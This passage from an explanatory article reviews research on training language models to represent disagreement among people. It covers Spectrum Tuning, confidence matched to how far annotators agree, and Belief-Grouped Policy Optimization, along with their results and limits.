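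The damage seems to be reversible. When the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the finished assistants, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same figure they got when they started from base models. Training in the same format on questions with right answers was much less effective, so the varied data seem to matter.

Raising the temperature did not have the same effect as Spectrum Tuning. Sorensen and colleagues tried eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on 22 tasks with many correct answers. Even when each model used its best temperature, the Spectrum-Tuned models produced the largest number of distinct correct answers.

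But these models are worse assistants. On general tests, they did about as well as base models and worse than ordinary assistants. They also often ignored specific instructions, such as to answer in five words. The largest had 14 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that giving the best single reply and representing a range of replies may conflict so much that people will need different models for each.

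### Matching stated confidence to agreement

An assistant could instead give one answer and vary how sure it sounds. Lu, Ji and colleagues (*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to do this when judging whether texts were sarcastic, offensive or positive in tone. For each text, the models gave a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 50% and 100%. They earned more reward when their confidence was close to the share of human annotators who chose that label. If three of five annotators called a post offensive, the best reply was "offensive" with 60% confidence.

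Compared with training the same model only on the majority label, the new method reduced the average gap between Qwen3's confidence and the annotators' split from 0.196 to 0.160 on offensive posts and from 0.216 to 0.146 on sarcasm. It did not reduce accuracy on the tasks it was trained for, and accuracy on offensive posts rose from 82% to 84%. The method transferred less well to other tasks. A model trained on tone and tested on sarcasm had a gap of 0.301, smaller than the untrained model's 0.423 but about twice the gap after training on sarcasm.

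Many people would want something close to this behaviour on contested value questions, though Lu and colleagues tested judgments about language rather than moral advice. The method also treats the level of agreement as the right level of confidence. That makes sense if the number predicts what the next annotator will say, but much less sense if a user takes "60% sure" to mean that the arguments for an answer are only slightly stronger than those against it.

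### Separating beliefs from doubt

Li and colleagues designed a method, Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization, to separate disagreement from uncertainty. The model first lists up to four beliefs that people might hold about a question. It estimates how common each belief is, which groups tend to hold it, and how its holders would answer, then combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole population. Such a list could also help an assistant present the main views and their approximate support. Li and colleagues describe other recent work that rewards a reply for covering people's perspectives, but that work doesn't estimate how common each perspective is.

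During training, the model has to learn which beliefs lie behind people's answers. It does this with Bayes' rule. In the parental-care example, half the country believes in repaying one's parents and says yes 90% of the time, while the other half prefers state care and says yes 20% of the time. If a respondent says yes, the probability that they believe in repayment is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

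Training then counts 82% of that answer towards the prediction for the repayment belief and 18% towards the prediction for the state-care belief. Respondents' group labels, such as political party, refine these weights. Training also rewards the model for lists that predict people's answers well, minus a small penalty for each belief listed. To find rare beliefs, the model proposes extra lists after seeing a few real answers, and training tests these lists on other people's answers. Once trained, the model needs only the question as input.

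Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on opinion surveys, ratings of chatbot safety, and reactions to paintings and photographs. They compared the method with several others that used the same data. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the whole population's answers on questions kept out of training:

| Training | OpinionQA, 2B | OpinionQA, 4B | GlobalOpinionQA, 2B | GlobalOpinionQA, 4B |
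|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| Reward for matching one person's answer | 0.104 | 0.182 | 0.124 | 0.225 |
| Fine-tuning on people's answer shares | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.046 |
| Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.031 |

Rewarding the models for matching a single person's answer made both worse, and the larger one much worse. The best way to earn that reward is to always predict the most common answer. With the other training methods, the larger model did better. Two sizes can't establish a trend, but here the effect of scale depended on what the training rewarded.

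In real surveys, nobody knows which belief led to each answer, so Li and colleagues also built an artificial test. Simulated people picked one of several objects by a fixed rule, such as the red object or the leftmost one. The rarest rule had 10% of the people following it, and the group labels matched people's rules only 70% of the time. The model sorted people by rule almost perfectly. Its divergence for followers of the rarest rule was 0.018, compared with 0.361 for fine-tuning on the group labels.

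The beliefs listed for real questions are less trustworthy, because different lists can lead to the same prediction. A belief can sound plausible and have a precise percentage even if nobody holds it. For a painting of a ruined city, the model estimated that 37% of viewers held a belief that would make them feel sad, but no annotator had chosen sadness. It also predicted that 41% of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, when 80% did.

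The method also depends on informative group labels. Without them, two equally convinced camps would produce the same training data as one population whose members are each torn, and the penalty on longer lists would favour a single belief. The model could then mistake a deep division for shared doubt. Li and colleagues used only real datasets whose labels helped to predict people's answers, so their results don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Training also uses up to about 13,600 tokens per question at each step, compared with 4,100 for the other reward-based methods. The tests measured only how well the models predict people's choices from fixed options, so they don't show how the training affects the models' ability to write, reason or give advice.
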